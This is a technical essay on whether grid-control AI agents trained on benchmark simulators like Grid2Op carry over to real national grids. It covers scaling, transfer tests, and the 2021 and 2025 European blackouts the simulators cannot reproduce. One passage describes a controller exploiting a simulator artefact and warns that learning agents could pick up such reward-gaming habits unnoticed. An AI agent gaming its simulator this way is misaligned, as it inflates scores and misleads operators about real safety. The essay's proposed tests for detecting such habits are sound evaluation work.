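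Splitting a run into copies works in Grid2Op only if the tester generates several possible continuations of the weather and demand, because each copy would otherwise read the same future from the scenario file. Splitting also helps little if the grid can go directly from apparent safety to a blackout. For example, if a town depends on a single lightly loaded line, there is no intermediate warning before the line fails and the town loses power.

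A worst-case search, such as training adversaries against the winners of the 2020 competitions, tries to find a failure without estimating how likely it is. One such failure refutes a claim that the agent withstands any single outage. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence, because a better search might have found one.

Testing every line outage, instead of a random sample, removes chance from the choice of outages. On the 118-substation network, checking the loss of each of the 186 lines at every five-minute step of a year takes about 20 million power-flow calculations, or 54 hours on one processor at 10 milliseconds each. Checking all 17,205 pairs of lines would take about seven months on the same processor, which a computer cluster could cut to a day or two. The year of weather and demand is still a sample, even when every outage is tested.

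The Balkan blackout of June 2024 shows what checking such a list can reveal. According to ENTSO-E, vegetation under a line in Montenegro caused a short circuit at 12:09, and the line tripped. The grid no longer met the N-1 rule, but nobody detected this in real time. At 12:21 vegetation also caused a line between Albania and Greece to trip, and three minutes later a cascade began. A complete check with an accurate model would have shown the problem before the second line tripped.

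The same incident shows why the probability of combined outages is hard to estimate. If each of the two lines tripped once a year at unrelated times, they would trip within 12 minutes of each other about once in 22,000 years. A large grid has many pairs of lines, so a coincidence between some pair is much more likely. But if operators have neglected the vegetation under both lines, the two outages have a shared cause, and multiplying their separate rates gives a figure that is far too low. ENTSO-E calls the second trip unrelated to the first, but it also recommends better vegetation management.

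### A national estimate and its weak points

NESO's figure of once in 30 years comes from a similar calculation, but without random sampling of whole weeks. NESO lists events that would suddenly remove generation or demand, estimates how often each one happens, and simulates how the grid's frequency would respond. It then adds up the probabilities of the events that would push the frequency past a threshold despite NESO's reserves.

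The 2025 edition shows how much the results depend on the list of probabilities. After reviewing the events of 2019 to 2024, NESO raised its estimate for one class of severe simultaneous losses from once every 20 years to once every 1.3 years. This cut the expected interval between drops to 49.2 hertz from 27 years to 7.3, before counting any extra reserve, although the grid itself was no less secure than before. The interval for drops to 48.8 hertz changed only from 30 years to 26. NESO then recommended holding another 200 megawatts of fast reserve, at a cost of about £3.2 million a year, which brought the estimates to 23 years for 49.2 hertz and 30 years for 48.8 hertz.

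The energy regulator, Ofgem, commissioned an independent review of this work. *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026) supports the general approach but finds too little published evidence for the simulations and the probabilities. The model treats the whole country as a single node with one frequency, whereas on the real grid frequency varies by location during a disturbance and protective equipment reacts to the local value. The simulation closely matched one recorded disturbance and came fairly close on another. For the disturbance of 9 August 2019, in which customers lost power, it gave a much deeper frequency drop than the real one, and Bell could not fully explain the difference. Such an error would overstate the risk, but it still leaves doubt about the severe events that matter most. Bell also notes that the method provides no way to decide what probability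 is acceptable.

NESO answers in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) that its model reproduces recorded events well and that its control room uses the same functions. A consultancy also rebuilt the simulation in different software and got the same curves, which is good evidence that NESO solves its equations correctly. Only comparisons with real disturbances can test whether the equations describe the grid, and the most severe disturbances offer the fewest comparisons. NESO says it set the probabilities of simultaneous events statistically, and cautiously, because such events are rare and the data are limited. Ofgem, the regulator, approved the policy in May 2026 after considering this evidence, according to its consultation page, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025).

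NESO estimates that for another £20 million a year it could hold enough reserve to cover all the simultaneous events in its analysis, if the market could supply that much. Its report then gives the remaining risk of a drop to 48.8 hertz as "0 times per year", with a note that the analysis covers all risks. The figure is zero because the calculation, like any of its kind, counts only the events on its list. A grid agent that withstood every listed outage in every simulated week would get the same zero, even if the real grid could fail in a way that the simulator leaves out.

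## What carries over from a small network to a large one

Even a perfect record on a 118-substation network puts an upper bound on the failure rate for that network only. The French transmission grid has about 7,000 nodes. Before relying on a published result, a transmission system operator has to judge whether the result would hold on a grid of that size, with different wiring and equipment.

### What grows with the network

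*The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* (Babaeinejadsarookolaee, Christie and colleagues, 2019) lists a snapshot of the French grid with 6,468 nodes and 9,000 lines and transformers. The table compares it with two benchmark grids. The times in the table are estimates for one processor. They assume that a power flow takes 10 milliseconds on the 118-substation grid and that the time is proportional to the number of nodes. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) measured nearly proportional growth between 2,000 and 10,000 nodes in *GENCO*.

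| | 14 substations | 118 substations | French snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines and transformers | 20 | 186 | 9,000 |
| Pairs that could fail together | 190 | 17,205 | 40.5 million |
| Numbers in an agent's observation | 473 | 4,460 | About 240,000 at the same ratio |
| Time to check every single outage | 0.02 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 82 minutes |
| Time to check every pair | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes | 8 months |

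The time to check all single outages grows with the square of the grid's size, because there are more outages and each takes longer to simulate. The time to check all pairs of outages grows with the cube. Operators use many processors to check the single outages. Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality* reports that MISO, which runs the grid in 15 US states and Manitoba, Canada, checks about 10,000 contingencies every few minutes.

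An agent that compares candidate actions has to repeat this work for each one. For a single decision, an N-1 check of 20 candidate actions takes 37 seconds on the 118-substation grid and would take 27 hours of processor time on the French grid. A design that relies on simulating many actions can therefore work well on a benchmark but be far too slow for a national grid, unless it has a large computer cluster or a good way to discard candidates early.

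### Why agents fail on 118 substations

MAPPO, the multi-agent method that did best on the 14-substation topology task, lasted only a few steps on the 118-substation one. The trained agents kept little spare capacity on the lines and rarely made useful changes to the topology. Marchesini and colleagues offer four explanations in MARL2Grid-TR.

Good actions are rarer on a large network than on a small one. On the 14-substation grid, the agent with the most actions has 89, so random trial would take 89 attempts on average to find one particular action and about 8,000 to find one particular sequence of two. On the 118-substation grid, one agent has 65,706 actions, and finding a particular sequence of two would take about 4.3 billion attempts. Most of this increase comes from a single very large substation rather than from the size of the grid, since the 36-substation grid already has an agent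 with 65,642 actions.

Relieving an overload in one zone can cause one in another. In the earlier triangle of 55 MW lines, suppose one agent controls the direct line and another controls the two lines through B. The first agent can clear its overload by opening its own line, but all 90 MW then flow through B, loading the second agent's lines to 1.64 times their limit. Marchesini and colleagues write that this difficulty does not appear on the 14-substation grid, so testing there would not have revealed it.

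Penalties also arrive late, and all the agents share them. On the 118-substation grid, each of the 11 agents sees only part of the grid. If a line overloads an hour after the switching action that caused the problem, those agents may have made 132 decisions in that hour, whereas the three agents on the 14-substation grid would have made 36.

Some actions cannot be undone in time, such as a switching operation that triggers an automatic trip. Agents that explore at random soon fail, so they get almost no practice at running the grid later in the day.

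Marchesini and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, but RL2Grid provides a partial test. Its single PPO agent saw the whole grid and chose from only 50 screened actions, so it did not face a partial view, coordination with other agents or a huge action list. Without a hand-written rule, it still survived no more than 7% of an episode on the 118-substation grids, so shortening the action list was not enough. Delayed penalties and irreversible steps could explain the poor result, as could features of RL2Grid itself, such as its low discount factor, its 48-hour training limit or a list of 50 actions that lacks the right ones.

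### Real substations

The two-busbar model leaves out some limits of real equipment. Marchesini and colleagues point out in RL2Grid that real operators can't switch every element to every busbar, and that the number of separate nodes a substation may form is limited. Some real substations also have more than two busbars, which allows more arrangements, including three-way splits. An agent trained on the two-busbar model may therefore have learned to rely on splits that real equipment can't make, and it has no experience of three-way splits.

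Practice also varies between TSOs. Some optimise topology and redispatch together and others handle them separately, so even an agent that works for one large operator may not suit another.

### How realistic the test networks are

Babaeinejadsarookolaee and colleagues surveyed public networks to build PGLib-OPF, a library for comparing optimal-power-flow programs. The IEEE power-flow cases, with 14 to 300 buses, lacked generator limits, line limits and generation costs, so the researchers filled these gaps with models fitted to other data. Larger networks can have similar gaps. The snapshots of the French grid came with limits for only some lines and no generation costs.

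The editors first tested 35 older datasets by comparing the cost of a standard solver's solution with a lower bound on the best possible cost. The gap was below 1% in most cases, so these datasets could hardly separate a good program from a mediocre one. After the editors revised the data, some gaps were much larger. Two of the 35 datasets had no valid solution, so even a good program would have failed on them and looked weak.

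Researchers who train grid agents also choose limits to suit their purpose. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) used limits that increase the contrast between the high-voltage and low-voltage parts of the 14-substation grid.

Large synthetic grids are invented networks meant to be realistic in size without revealing confidential details of real ones. A well-known example is the 2,000-bus Texas case, which is laid out over the state's real geography. A US government programme paid for several synthetic grids, which their designers built to match the statistics of real networks. Validation compares properties such as the number of lines per substation, line lengths and generator sizes. If these match well, the grid is reasonable to use for studying how computing time grows with network size, or how far the effects of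 an outage typically spread, but a TSO can't use it to find the weak points of its own grid.

Puech and colleagues write that no established measure shows how closely synthetic operating conditions resemble real ones, or how well performance on synthetic benchmarks carries over to a real grid.

Puech and colleagues compared 15,000 states of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec's network, recorded in 2024, with 15,000 that their software had generated for the same network. They calculated the entropy of each quantity, which measures how evenly its values spread over their possible range. The entropies of the two sets were close, except that reactive demand varied more in the recorded states. But this method treats each quantity separately, so two datasets could have identical entropies even if demand peaks in windy weeks in one and in calm weeks in the other. How the quantities combine matters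 more for safety than the spread of each one. The researchers had also simplified the network by merging its roughly 2,600 nodes into 1,200.

### Tests with unfamiliar outages

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so one built for 473 readings can't accept 4,460. A graph neural network avoids this restriction by applying the same small function at every node and combining the result with information from the node's neighbours. It can therefore run on a power network of any size, but experiments are needed to show whether its answers there are good.

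In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova tested a modest kind of transfer on the 14-substation grid. They trained neural networks to imitate search programs that choose actions by simulation, using data from the complete grid and six versions with one line missing. They tested the networks on two further versions, each with a different line missing, and also ran them as agents on single days with random outages of those two lines.

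| Neural network | Same choice as the search program, familiar outages | Same choice, unfamiliar outages | Days completed, unfamiliar outages | Days completed with an N-1 search as backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 35% | 83.7% | 94.5% |
| Graph, usual design | 73% | 61% | 86.1% | 95.7% |
| Graph, improved design | 79% | 65% | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Graph, improved, trained on these outages | Not tested | 81% | 92.7% | 98.5% |

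(The usual design passes information only between elements on the same busbar or at opposite ends of a line. The improved one also connects the two busbars of a substation.)

Graph networks performed much better on the unfamiliar outages. The ordinary network chose the same action as the search program less than half as often as before but still completed most days, probably because several actions often solve the same problem. An agent that did nothing completed 54% of days.

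The backup search reduced failures for every network, but failures were still more common under outages that weren't in the training data. With the backup, the improved graph network failed on 4.6% of days, three times as often as the version trained on those outages. These results cover only two missing lines on a grid that was otherwise familiar from training.

A competition backed by RTE included a similar test on a network of 118 substations. Entrants had to predict power flows faster than an ordinary solver (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis*). The models trained on 300,000 grid states with at most one line disconnected. One test set also had one line out, and a harder set of 200,000 states had two lines out in the same region.

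The winning team used a neural network only for a first guess at the voltage angles, then solved the physical equations on a graphics processor. It earned full marks for accuracy on both sets. The runner-up built some physical laws into its model, and its score fell from full marks on the first set to 83% on the second. The third-placed team relied on data alone, and its score fell from 67% to 33%. Three entries are too few to prove a pattern, but the order makes sense because the equations stay the same when a second line fails.

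GENCO, a neural network from IBM Research and its partners that predicts a grid's state, also performs fairly well with more outages than it was trained on. Puech and colleagues trained it on the 2,000-bus Texas grid with up to two elements out of service and tested it with up to 20 out. Its median error was 2.85 times lower than the DC approximation's with one element out and 1.5 times lower with 20 out.

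### Tests on unfamiliar grids

A model that worked on any grid would save a great deal of computing. Puech and colleagues needed 46 processor-hours to generate about 200,000 optimal-power-flow examples for the 118-bus grid, and 3,628 processor-hours for a 10,000-bus grid. To see how far current models are from this goal, they compared GENCO with three other models trained only on the 118-bus grid. The table shows the average power imbalance at a node in each model's predictions, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that combines active and reactive power.

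| Method | 118 buses (training grid) | 57 buses | 500 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENCO | 0.27 | 49 | 870 |
| CANOS-PF | 4.0 | 170 | 2,300 |
| PFNet | 34 | 230 | 8,300 |
| GNS-S | 35 | 3,300 | 2,400 |
| Ordinary AC solver | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |

On the 118-bus grid used for training, GENCO's error is about 0.3% of the power at an average node. On the 57-bus grid, the error is about as large as the power itself, which makes the prediction useless. The 57-bus grid is smaller, so size alone can't be the cause. The models had learned the 118-bus grid rather than the laws of power flow. GENCO and CANOS-PF still ranked first and second on all three grids, so the results on the training grid showed which models would perform least badly on the other two.

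Pretraining GENCO on 100 networks cut from larger ones doubled its data efficiency when it adapted to a new grid, according to Brookhaven Lab, which worked on the project. Performance on unseen grids without adaptation remains "an open challenge".

*Towards Systematic Generalization for Power Grid Optimization Problems* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A model trained on several networks solved two planning problems, optimal power flow and unit commitment (deciding which power stations run), on larger, unseen networks with constraint violations below 0.6%. The tasks and error measures differ from GENCO's, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But violations in unit commitment grew roughly with the number of buses to the power of 0.84, a sixfold increase between 14 and 118 buses. If that trend continued to 7,000 buses, which is a very long extrapolation, violations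 would grow another thirtyfold.

These models predict or plan a single state of the grid, while an agent runs the grid for a week or a month, and its errors affect the states it has to handle later. There is much less evidence on whether agents transfer. Malik moved agents to a larger grid without retraining, but the test was so easy that every agent survived it.

### Conclusions that change with size

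GENCO also shows how a study's verdict can depend on where the study stops. On the 118-bus grid, its fastest version solves power flows only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary AC solver, but its errors are 17 times smaller than those of the DC approximation. On a 10,000-bus grid, it is 29 times as fast as the AC solver, but its errors are larger than those of the DC approximation. Puech and colleagues recommend the ordinary solver for grids of up to 500 buses and consider GENCO a good alternative from 2,000 buses upwards. (They used one AC solver on the smaller grids and another on the larger ones, which may account for part of the jump in relative speed.)

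For state estimation, the ranking changes in the other direction. GENCO was more accurate than the classical method on the smallest grids but less accurate on the larger ones, although the largest grid in that test had only 118 buses. Someone who tested both methods only on 14 buses would have chosen the less accurate one for 118 buses.

### Whether 118 substations are enough

In MARL2Grid-TR, Marchesini and colleagues argue that the 118-substation grid is large enough to expose the core difficulties of coordination, safety and combinatorial choice, and small enough for extensive experiments. They regard grids with thousands of buses as a long-term goal that first requires substantially better algorithms.

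The objection to small cases is that their results don't predict results on large ones, and GENCO's reversals support it. In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues say larger environments are essential if solutions are to apply to real grids. Leyli-abadi and colleagues found the entries in their competition "highly use-case specific", and they suggest a future contest in which models train on a small grid and are tested on a larger one.

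Both positions are reasonable because they apply to different results. If a method still fails on 118 substations, testing it on a larger grid would add little except computation. Once it succeeds there, the benchmark can't show how large a grid it could handle. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completes more than nine out of ten test weeks on a grid of that size, so a larger network would now be a more informative test of it.

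An agent that fails to keep a small grid running will usually fail on a large one too, because the large grid has similar local problems as well as new ones. There is no obvious reason to expect the constrained agents that did worse than inaction on 14 substations to do better on 7,000. There are exceptions, because a larger grid can also offer more routes for the power and more generators to adjust. In RL2Grid, PPO's redispatch agent survived a little longer on a 118-substation grid with batteries than on the 14-substation one. GENCO's results show that poor speed on a small grid predicts speed on a large one even less reliably.

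Flaws in a score carry over to a larger network because they come from the score's formula, and the larger network can make them worse. A single overload barely changes MARL2Grid-TR's redispatch reward on the 118-substation grid, and the overload's effect would be almost 50 times smaller on a grid with 9,000 lines.

If an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one part of an agent, has a large effect on a small network, the direction of that effect is fairly likely to carry over to a large one. RL2Grid tested two hand-written rules with three algorithms on four grids, and adding a rule raised the survival rate in 23 of the 24 comparisons. But which rule worked better did not carry over from the 14-substation grid to the larger ones. In MARL2Grid-TR, where several agents share control, one of the two rules, the idle rule, hurt performance.

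Survival rates, loading thresholds and action lists are specific to the grid on which researchers measured or chose them. Manczak and colleagues note that successful competition entries often used hard-coded sets of topologies that the teams had found before training. Such a list refers to particular busbars at particular substations, so it has no meaning on another grid. A TSO could reuse the method for finding these topologies, but would have to run the search on its own grid and test the resulting agent from scratch.

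## Failures that the simulator does not contain

A Grid2Op model of the whole French grid would use the same physics as the 14-substation network. It would still calculate the grid's state only once every five minutes, after every disturbance had settled. In the April 2025 blackout of Spain and Portugal, total collapse came 27 seconds after the first major trip, less than a tenth of that interval, and lightly loaded lines were part of the cause.

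### What can happen between two snapshots

When a large power station trips, the remaining generators slow down as their spinning rotors supply the missing energy until reserves respond, and the grid's frequency falls within seconds. If it falls too far, automatic equipment disconnects customers, and other generators may disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage. This can happen without any line being overloaded. Grid2Op's power flow does not model frequency, so the slack generator covers any imbalance at once and the next snapshot looks normal.

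The generators on an alternating-current grid also have to turn in step. The power that one region can send to another over a line with reactance X is

P = (V₁V₂/X) sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends and δ is the phase angle between them. The power peaks at 90°, and this peak is unrelated to the current at which the line overheats.

Suppose two identical lines carry 900 MW from a small region to a much larger one. Each line has a thermal limit of 1,500 MVA and can transfer at most 1,000 MW. The voltage angle across the lines is 27°, and each is loaded to about 0.3 of its thermal limit. If lightning trips one line, the power-flow equations still have a solution, in which the other line carries all 900 MW at an angle of 64° and a loading of about 0.7. Grid2Op would show that solution in its next snapshot and continue the simulation.

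On a real grid, the angle can't jump from 27° to 64°. Just after the trip, the remaining line transmits only 450 MW, so the small region has a surplus of 450 MW and its generators speed up. They are still running too fast when the angle reaches 64°, so the angle keeps growing. Beyond 64° the line carries more than 900 MW and slows them down, but only until 116°, where sin δ has fallen back to 0.9. With little damping, the generators gain about twice as much energy before 64° as the line can remove between 64° and 116°. The region falls out of step and relays cut the line, even though the grid would have passed an N-1 check based on line loading.

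Voltage can rise too high on a grid when its lines are lightly loaded. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of its current. Suppose a long line produces 100 Mvar (megavars, the unit of reactive power) and absorbs the same amount at a loading of 0.4. At a loading of 0.2, it absorbs only 25 Mvar and adds the remaining 75 Mvar to the grid, which raises the voltage. If the voltage gets too high, power stations disconnect to protect their equipment.

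Grid2Op's AC power flow calculates voltages, but high voltage doesn't trip any equipment. Some of the benchmarks' rules even encourage actions that can raise voltage. MARL2Grid-TR's redispatch reward favors reducing the load on lines, and the hand-written rule that Marchesini and colleagues use for redispatch reconnects any available line before it does anything else. Operators sometimes leave a line disconnected on purpose. On the day of the 2021 incident described below, Croatia's TSO had switched off a lightly loaded 400 kV line to Hungary to lower the voltage.

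Real protection relays respond to more than lasting overloads. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), the most common types include distance relays, which divide the voltage on a line by its current. A low ratio normally means a short circuit. But when two regions fall out of step, the voltage drops and the current rises, so the ratio can be low without a short circuit, and the relay may disconnect an undamaged line in less than a second.

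Wind farms, solar plants and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose behaviour depends on software. A faulty controller can make power and voltage swing back and forth across a region. If the swings grow, they can trip equipment or make regions lose synchronism with each other. Grid2Op does not show these swings because it calculates only a settled state for each five-minute step, in which a 0.2-hertz oscillation completes 60 cycles.

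Finally, the simulator waits while an agent computes, then carries out any legal action exactly as ordered. Operators in a real control room have to phone people, start power stations and work with readings that may be missing or wrong. If a meter reads a few per cent low, a relay may already be counting down to a trip while the operators think they still have margin.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

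ENTSO-E's investigators published their final report on 20 March 2026. The media briefing on it, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the event as Europe's first overvoltage blackout and finds no single root cause.

At noon, wind and solar plants produced about 70% of Spain's electricity. Most ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Bialek counts only ten conventional power stations regulating voltage, few of them in the south, where much of the solar power was.

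Two oscillations then crossed the grid. Operators reconnected ten 400 kV lines to strengthen it. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish TSO, reports in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that its operators also cut scheduled exports to France by 1,300 MW. The oscillations stopped, but all three measures raised the voltage.

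The table combines ENTSO-E's sequence with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which summarise the investigators' final and factual reports.

| Time | Event | Could a Grid2Op-type simulator produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 hertz, driven by converter controls in southern Spain | No |
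| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation at 0.21 hertz between Iberia and eastern Europe | No |
| Until 12:32 | Line loadings fall and voltage rises after the operators' measures | Partly |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; small ones lose another 208 MW; net demand on local grids rises by 317 MW | Only if the scenario contains these changes |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection trips a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW | No |
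| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW | No |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW | No |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, Iberia starts to lose step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins | No |
| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | AC links to Morocco and France open | Only as outages imposed from outside |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the grid collapses | Only as the end of an episode |

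Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, and its loss also reduced the flow on the lines leading north. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect. When the transformer near Granada tripped, for example, the grid lost 165 Mvar of absorption and the local voltage rose from about 418 to 424 kV. Automatic load shedding, which normally stabilizes a grid that is short of generation, made the overvoltage worse by further reducing the flow on the lines. The direct-current link kept sending 1,000 MW to France almost until the end because its controller was set to constant power.

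The human responses were too slow. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch the rest by hand. Red Eléctrica had also asked a gas-fired plant in the south to start up and help control the voltage, but it would not have been ready until 14:00.

A simulator with five-minute steps would have produced a snapshot at 12:30, when voltages were still within Spain's limits, and another at 12:35, when Spain and Portugal had blacked out. ENTSO-E's incident classification scale would not have counted the high voltage in Spain as a violation. According to a chapter of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), the voltage was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds, and the scale requires more than 30.

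An agent trained on line loading would have seen a grid that seemed to be getting safer. All tasks in MARL2Grid-TR share features for line loading, generator output, demand, line status and overload counters, but not for voltage. As the operators reconnected lines and cut exports, average loading fell, so the redispatch reward would have risen. An agent with an idle rule would have done nothing as long as no line approached its limit. N-1 analysis might not have helped either. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the TSOs' calculations had found the grid N-1 secure that morning.

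Designers could bring Grid2Op closer to this event without simulating every second. In the standard power flow, each generator holds the voltage at its node at a target value, which Spain's renewable plants did not do. Designers could instead give renewable plants a fixed power factor and disconnect any generator whose voltage passes a threshold. The simulator could then repeat the power flow until nothing more trips, as it already does for overloaded lines.

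The thresholds would be hard to get right. The Granada transformer tripped because of high voltage on its 220 kV side, while the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV. Red Eléctrica, which is a party to the dispute, argues that several plants disconnected when they should have stayed on. In April 2026, Spain's regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and power companies. But the investigators also found protection settings that diverged from the rules, and the causes of many trips remain unknown. A simulator that assumed every plant followed the grid code would have left out part of the cascade.

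The investigators' simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine. They also showed that more inertia, meaning more energy stored in spinning machines, would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe, according to the final report as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. A benchmark that added frequency but left out voltage-dependent trips would still miss this kind of failure.

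### The split of continental Europe, 8 January 2021

The Ernestinovo substation in Croatia has two busbars joined by a switch called a coupler. On the afternoon of 8 January 2021, about 5.8 GW was flowing from south-eastern Europe to the north-west across the boundary where the grid later split. According to Modern Power Systems, the lines to Bosnia and Serbia were on one busbar and the lines towards Hungary and north-western Croatia were on the other, so the coupler carried the flow between the two groups.

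| Time | Event | Could a Grid2Op-type simulator produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The coupler carries 1,736 amperes | No, because the substation is a single node |
| 14:00:59 | Its current reaches 1,931 amperes, above the alarm limit of 1,920 | No |
| 14:04:21 | Its relay measures more than 2,080 amperes and starts a five-second timer | No |
| 14:04:26 | The coupler opens | Only as a substation split |
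| 14:04:28 | Two transformers that still connected the busbars through the 110 kV grid trip on overload | Yes, but not this quickly under the default rules |
| 14:04:49 | A 400 kV line in Serbia, Subotica–Novi Sad, trips on overload | Yes, but minutes later under the default rules |
| 14:04:52–14:04:55 | Eleven more lines and transformers trip, from Romania to the Adriatic | Not as a loss of synchronism |
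| 14:05:09 | The last trip, 43 seconds after the first | No |

The two-busbar model used in the benchmarks treats connected busbars as one node, so it has no coupler current to check. According to ENTSO-E, the grid model that the Croatian TSO, HOPS, supplied for security calculations also merged the two busbars into one node, so these calculations could not automatically include the loss of the coupler.

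At 14:00, the coupler was at 104.8% of its permanent limit. The most heavily loaded line in ENTSO-E's comparison was at 88%, and a transformer in Romania was at 98.7%. An agent with a 95% idle rule would therefore have taken control because of the Romanian transformer, and none of its readings would have pointed to Ernestinovo. Its next snapshot, at 14:05:00, would have come after all but two of the trips.

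A static simulator could still have given a useful warning. Opening the coupler has the same electrical effect as splitting a substation, which is one of a topology agent's ordinary actions. When the investigators removed the coupler from a model of the grid at 14:00, the calculated load on the Subotica–Novi Sad line was 114% of its limit. (Another line reached 142%, but they doubted its data.) An agent could have found such overloads with Grid2Op's `simulate` function if its designers had programmed it to test that split as a possible fault.

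Under Grid2Op's default rules, a line at 114% stays in service for about ten minutes, but the Serbian line's protection disconnected it after 20 seconds. An agent that had learned to use those ten minutes would have acted too late.

The remaining trips had a different cause. Before the coupler opened, the voltage angle between Switzerland and the eastern end of the grid was already close to 90°. ENTSO-E concludes that the grid could no longer recover once it lost the Serbian line. The two regions fell out of step, and distance relays opened most of the remaining connections. The investigators reproduced this in a dynamic simulation. In Grid2Op, an AC power flow might have failed to converge, which would at least have signalled the failure. The DC approximation replaces sin δ with δ, so it puts no maximum on power transfer and would have given a solution for any angle.

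The relay and the control room also had different readings, because they used separate windings of the measuring transformer. The control room's display showed 1,989 amperes, or 95.6% of the trip setting, at almost the same moment that the relay measured more than 100%. An action filter that used the control room's reading, with a limit of 98% of the trip setting, would not have detected a problem.

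Operators had almost three and a half minutes between the permanent alarm and the trip. They spent this time on calls between three levels of control centre, then chose a topology action, connecting an out-of-service line to Hungary through an auxiliary busbar to relieve the coupler. They did not carry it out in time. This is a good argument for a fast agent that suggests switching actions, but only if its model contains the coupler and the auxiliary busbar.

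### Failures that real grids do not have

Grid2Op would have ended the episode when the grid split in January 2021. In reality, both parts kept running, customers lost little power, and operators reconnected the grid at 15:08. The split left the north-west 5.8 GW short of generation and the south-east with a 5.8 GW surplus, so frequency fell to 49.74 Hz in the north-west and rose to 50.6 Hz in the south-east. Generators adjusted their output automatically, industrial customers in France and Italy with contracts for such emergencies lost about 1.7 GW of supply, and direct-current links from Scandinavia and Great Britain delivered almost 600 MW more to the north-west.

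Grid2Op has none of these reserves, so an episode can end because the generators fall 10 MW short of the increase needed in one step. A real grid would cover that gap from reserves, and its frequency would barely change. Redispatch that the generators could not deliver also caused most failures of the bare optimisation program that Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested, and many of those failures might not have been blackouts on a real grid. An agent may therefore learn to avoid useful redispatch because small imbalances can end an episode.

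The simulator also ends an episode when the power-flow solver fails only because of a bad starting guess, and the agent then learns to avoid a topology that would have worked. Researchers could catch many of these cases by re-solving the failed state with a different solver or starting guess.

Grid2Op's automatic trip after a fixed number of steps is partly realistic, since the relay at Ernestinovo also had a timer. But that relay waited seconds rather than minutes, and it reset only when the current fell 5% below the trip setting. Grid2Op's counter resets whenever the loading falls below 1, so an agent can keep a line in service through any number of short overloads. Survival rates can't show whether any agent has learned to do this.

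One controller from the competitions, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' 2026 entry, exploited an artefact by keeping a line open in each region so that the opponent would cancel its attacks there. Its developers built this behaviour in deliberately, documented it and measured its effect. A learning agent could pick up the same behaviour without anyone noticing, because open lines would lead to longer episodes and more reward.

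Researchers can look for such habits by changing one artificial rule at a time and running the trained agent again. They could allow one overloaded step instead of two, or redirect a cancelled attack to another line. If survival falls sharply when the opponent merely chooses a different target, the agent was probably relying on the old rule. A fall after shortening the overload limit is harder to interpret, because the shorter limit also gives a good agent less time to act.

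### What the benchmark designers claim

In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues call improving the realism of grid simulators "a necessary next step" towards deployment. Their tasks concern only overloads. It is reasonable to study overloads separately, because other automatic systems and staff manage frequency, voltage and protection on a real grid. It also takes much less computation. A simulator that computed the grid every 10 milliseconds instead of every five minutes would need 30,000 steps to cover the same five minutes.

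MARL2Grid-TR (Marchesini et al.) describes Grid2Op as "high-fidelity". That is fair for Grid2Op's AC power flow, compared with the simpler models in other environments, but not for its relays or for anything that happens within a step.

The events of 2025 also show that congestion can't be separated completely from the rest of grid operation. Reconnecting a line or shifting generation between locations changes voltages and angles as well as loadings, whatever the reason. An agent that manages only congestion can therefore cause a failure that its simulator does not model. Checking voltage limits during training would add little computation, since the AC power flow already produces the voltages. Checking whether regions stay synchronized requires a dynamic simulation, which an operator could run on the few actions an agent proposes. After the 2021 split, ENTSO-E recommended that TSOs assess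 this stability margin on critical corridors, both in operational planning and in real time.

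## The steps between a benchmark result and a control room

A transmission system operator can bring an agent into use in stages, each closer to live operation than the last, and stop when a stage turns up a problem. After the benchmark, a cautious sequence has six stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent proposes actions for recorded states of the operator's own grid | Mistakes on real substations and in real combinations of weather, demand and outages |
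| Security check | The operator's own software tests each proposal against the full contingency list | Overloads and voltage problems after a fault, and errors in the agent's simpler model |
| Training simulator | Operators work with the agent during staged incidents | Whether staff understand its advice and notice when it is bad |
| Shadow running | The agent receives live data, but nobody carries out its proposals | Late, missing or wrong data, and situations that nobody thought to stage |
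| Advice | An operator accepts or rejects each proposal | How the real grid responds, and how one action affects the next |
| Limited automatic action | The agent controls a few devices within fixed limits | Errors that an operator used to catch, and clashes with other automatic controls |

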